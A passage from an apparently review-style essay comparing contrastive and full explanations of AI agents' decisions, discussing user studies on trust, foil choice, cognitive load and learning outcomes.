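| The drone flies to the depot to collect supplies | It has no supplies and isn't at the depot | No significant preference |

The evidence on trust was more consistent. With contrastive explanations, median trust was 3.5 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, although the paper gives conflicting information about which median belongs to which system. For both systems, trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Without any explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group.

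Winikoff also cites people's ratings of their own understanding as evidence for contrastive explanations, but this evidence is weaker. The difference was significant for only one of the six decisions, the mixing by hand (p = 0.041). With six independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 26% chance of at least one such result even if the explanations have no effect. People given a contrastive explanation were also more confident that the robot's first two decisions were correct. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations or their level of detail.

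For two decisions, flipping the pancake and flying to the charging station, people who received no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received a full explanation. Winikoff suspects that an explanation that is too long or complex can reduce trust and confidence.

The full explanations were also clumsy. When the robot takes the ingredients from the cupboard, its reasons include that it hasn't collected the ingredients, that it hasn't collected everything it needs, and that it wants to collect everything it needs. In the last two drone decisions, the full explanation mentions a task to guide the rescuer, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions leave out that task, which may explain some of the difference in trust in the drone. Better-written full explanations might have done as well as the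 contrastive ones.

### Whose foil it is

The preferences in the table make more sense if we ask what people would have expected instead. Someone who sees a robot flip a pancake may wonder why it does so now. The full answer includes the reason that the first side is ready. The contrastive answer leaves this out because its foil was tossing the pancake in the air, an option Winikoff suggests people hadn't considered.

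The same explanation fits the drone. It had just agreed to guide a rescuer, so the obvious question is why it flew somewhere else. Only the full answer mentions the reason, which is the low battery. The contrastive answer explains why the drone didn't start charging on the spot. In the first two decisions, the answers do address natural alternatives, buying ingredients and using a mixer. This explanation came after the results, but it fits all four significant preferences. It also suggests that a wrong guess about the foil can cancel the benefit of a shorter answer. Little is known about how good such guesses are, since *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) reports finding no earlier work on whether language models infer the same foils as people.

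*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested different foils directly, though not with a reinforcement-learning agent. Its 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals and levels of fitness. They answered five questions alone, then 14 in which most groups had advice from an AI system, then five more alone. The one-sided explanations listed everything in favour of the recommended exercise. The contrastive explanations covered only how the recommended exercise differed from another one. This other exercise was a random one, the participant's own choice, or the one a person would pick according to a model trained on other people's answers.

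| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

The percentages are adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions. Only the contrast with the predicted choice was significantly better than the one-sided explanation. Most of that 8-point gain seems to depend on a sensible foil, because a random foil produced a gain of only 2 points, but the difference between the predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs, so their test may understate how much the foil matters.

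Surprisingly, the participant's own choice did no better as a foil than the predicted one, although it should be the perfect foil. But people in that group saw the explanation only after they had committed to an answer, and they felt less competent and less in control than those who saw the predicted foil. If they had picked the recommended exercise, they received a one-sided explanation instead. A user who asks an agent "why not Right?" has requested the comparison, so it may feel quite different from an uninvited correction.

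### How much the user has to compare

The maze trees covered a whole policy, while Winikoff's answers covered one action at a time. This could explain some of the difference between the results, because the alternative to a single action is easy to remember. But contrasts between whole policies can work too. Narayanan and colleagues cite an experiment by Amitai and Amir in which people chose better between two agents when they saw a summary of the agents' disagreements than when they saw a complete summary of each. That task required a comparison, whereas people in the maze study only had to predict Bob's move, so thinking about Alice was extra work.

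It should also help if people know the other policy from experience and can see it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, most participants saw the old and updated policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update. They were significantly better at judging whether the update had helped when they saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The foil was a policy they had just watched and corrected, and it stayed on the screen, so they didn't have to remember it. The experiment shows which contrast to choose, but it doesn't show whether a contrast is better than a complete demonstration, because no group saw the new policy alone.

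A contrast can also give people more to process. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) explained a collision-avoidance system's plans to four experienced ship's officers. The system simulates many possible courses and picks the one with the lowest total cost. The display compared the chosen course with the original route and with one alternative a seafarer might consider, such as slowing down. Each comparison gave only the objective on which the chosen course improved most, such as the passing distance between the ships.

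This is close to an explanation by expected consequences, although the system is a planner, not a learning agent. The officers found the comparisons highly valuable when several vessels were involved, but the comparisons could also increase their mental workload. Jose and colleagues suggest showing them on demand or only in certain situations. The study had four participants and no group that received complete explanations, so its findings are an early indication at most. Another drawback is that the short text left out any objective on which the alternative was better.

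A contrast is most likely to save effort when the user already has the foil in mind and the two options have a lot in common. It adds effort when the user first has to learn the foil, or when the answer introduces options the user wasn't considering. On the grid, a user who has already planned the route along the wall only needs to hear about the risk of a trap, but anyone who hadn't thought of that route has to picture it first.

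### What the studies measured

The studies also measured different things. Narayanan and colleagues mainly measured speed, while Winikoff measured preferences, trust and people's opinions of their own understanding. Their results don't necessarily conflict, because a contrastive answer could take longer to use and still increase trust.

People don't always prefer the shorter answer either. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) had 698 people rank six styles of explanation for decisions about loans, medical diagnoses, travel times and films. People ranked complete explanations first overall for trust, usefulness and understanding, even though they found it harder to pick out the important information in them. Contrastive styles were the most popular only for a refused loan, where the foil is obvious because the applicant wanted the loan. Ahn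 and colleagues didn't test what people learned from the explanations.

When researchers do test people, the result can depend on the timing of the test. While participants in the exercise study had the AI's advice, they were right 58% of the time with one-sided explanations and 56% with the predicted foil, which is not a significant difference. The benefit of the contrast appeared only afterwards, when they worked alone, and how much they learned did not correlate with how competent they felt. The maze experiment tested people only while they could see the tree, so it could not have detected a later benefit.
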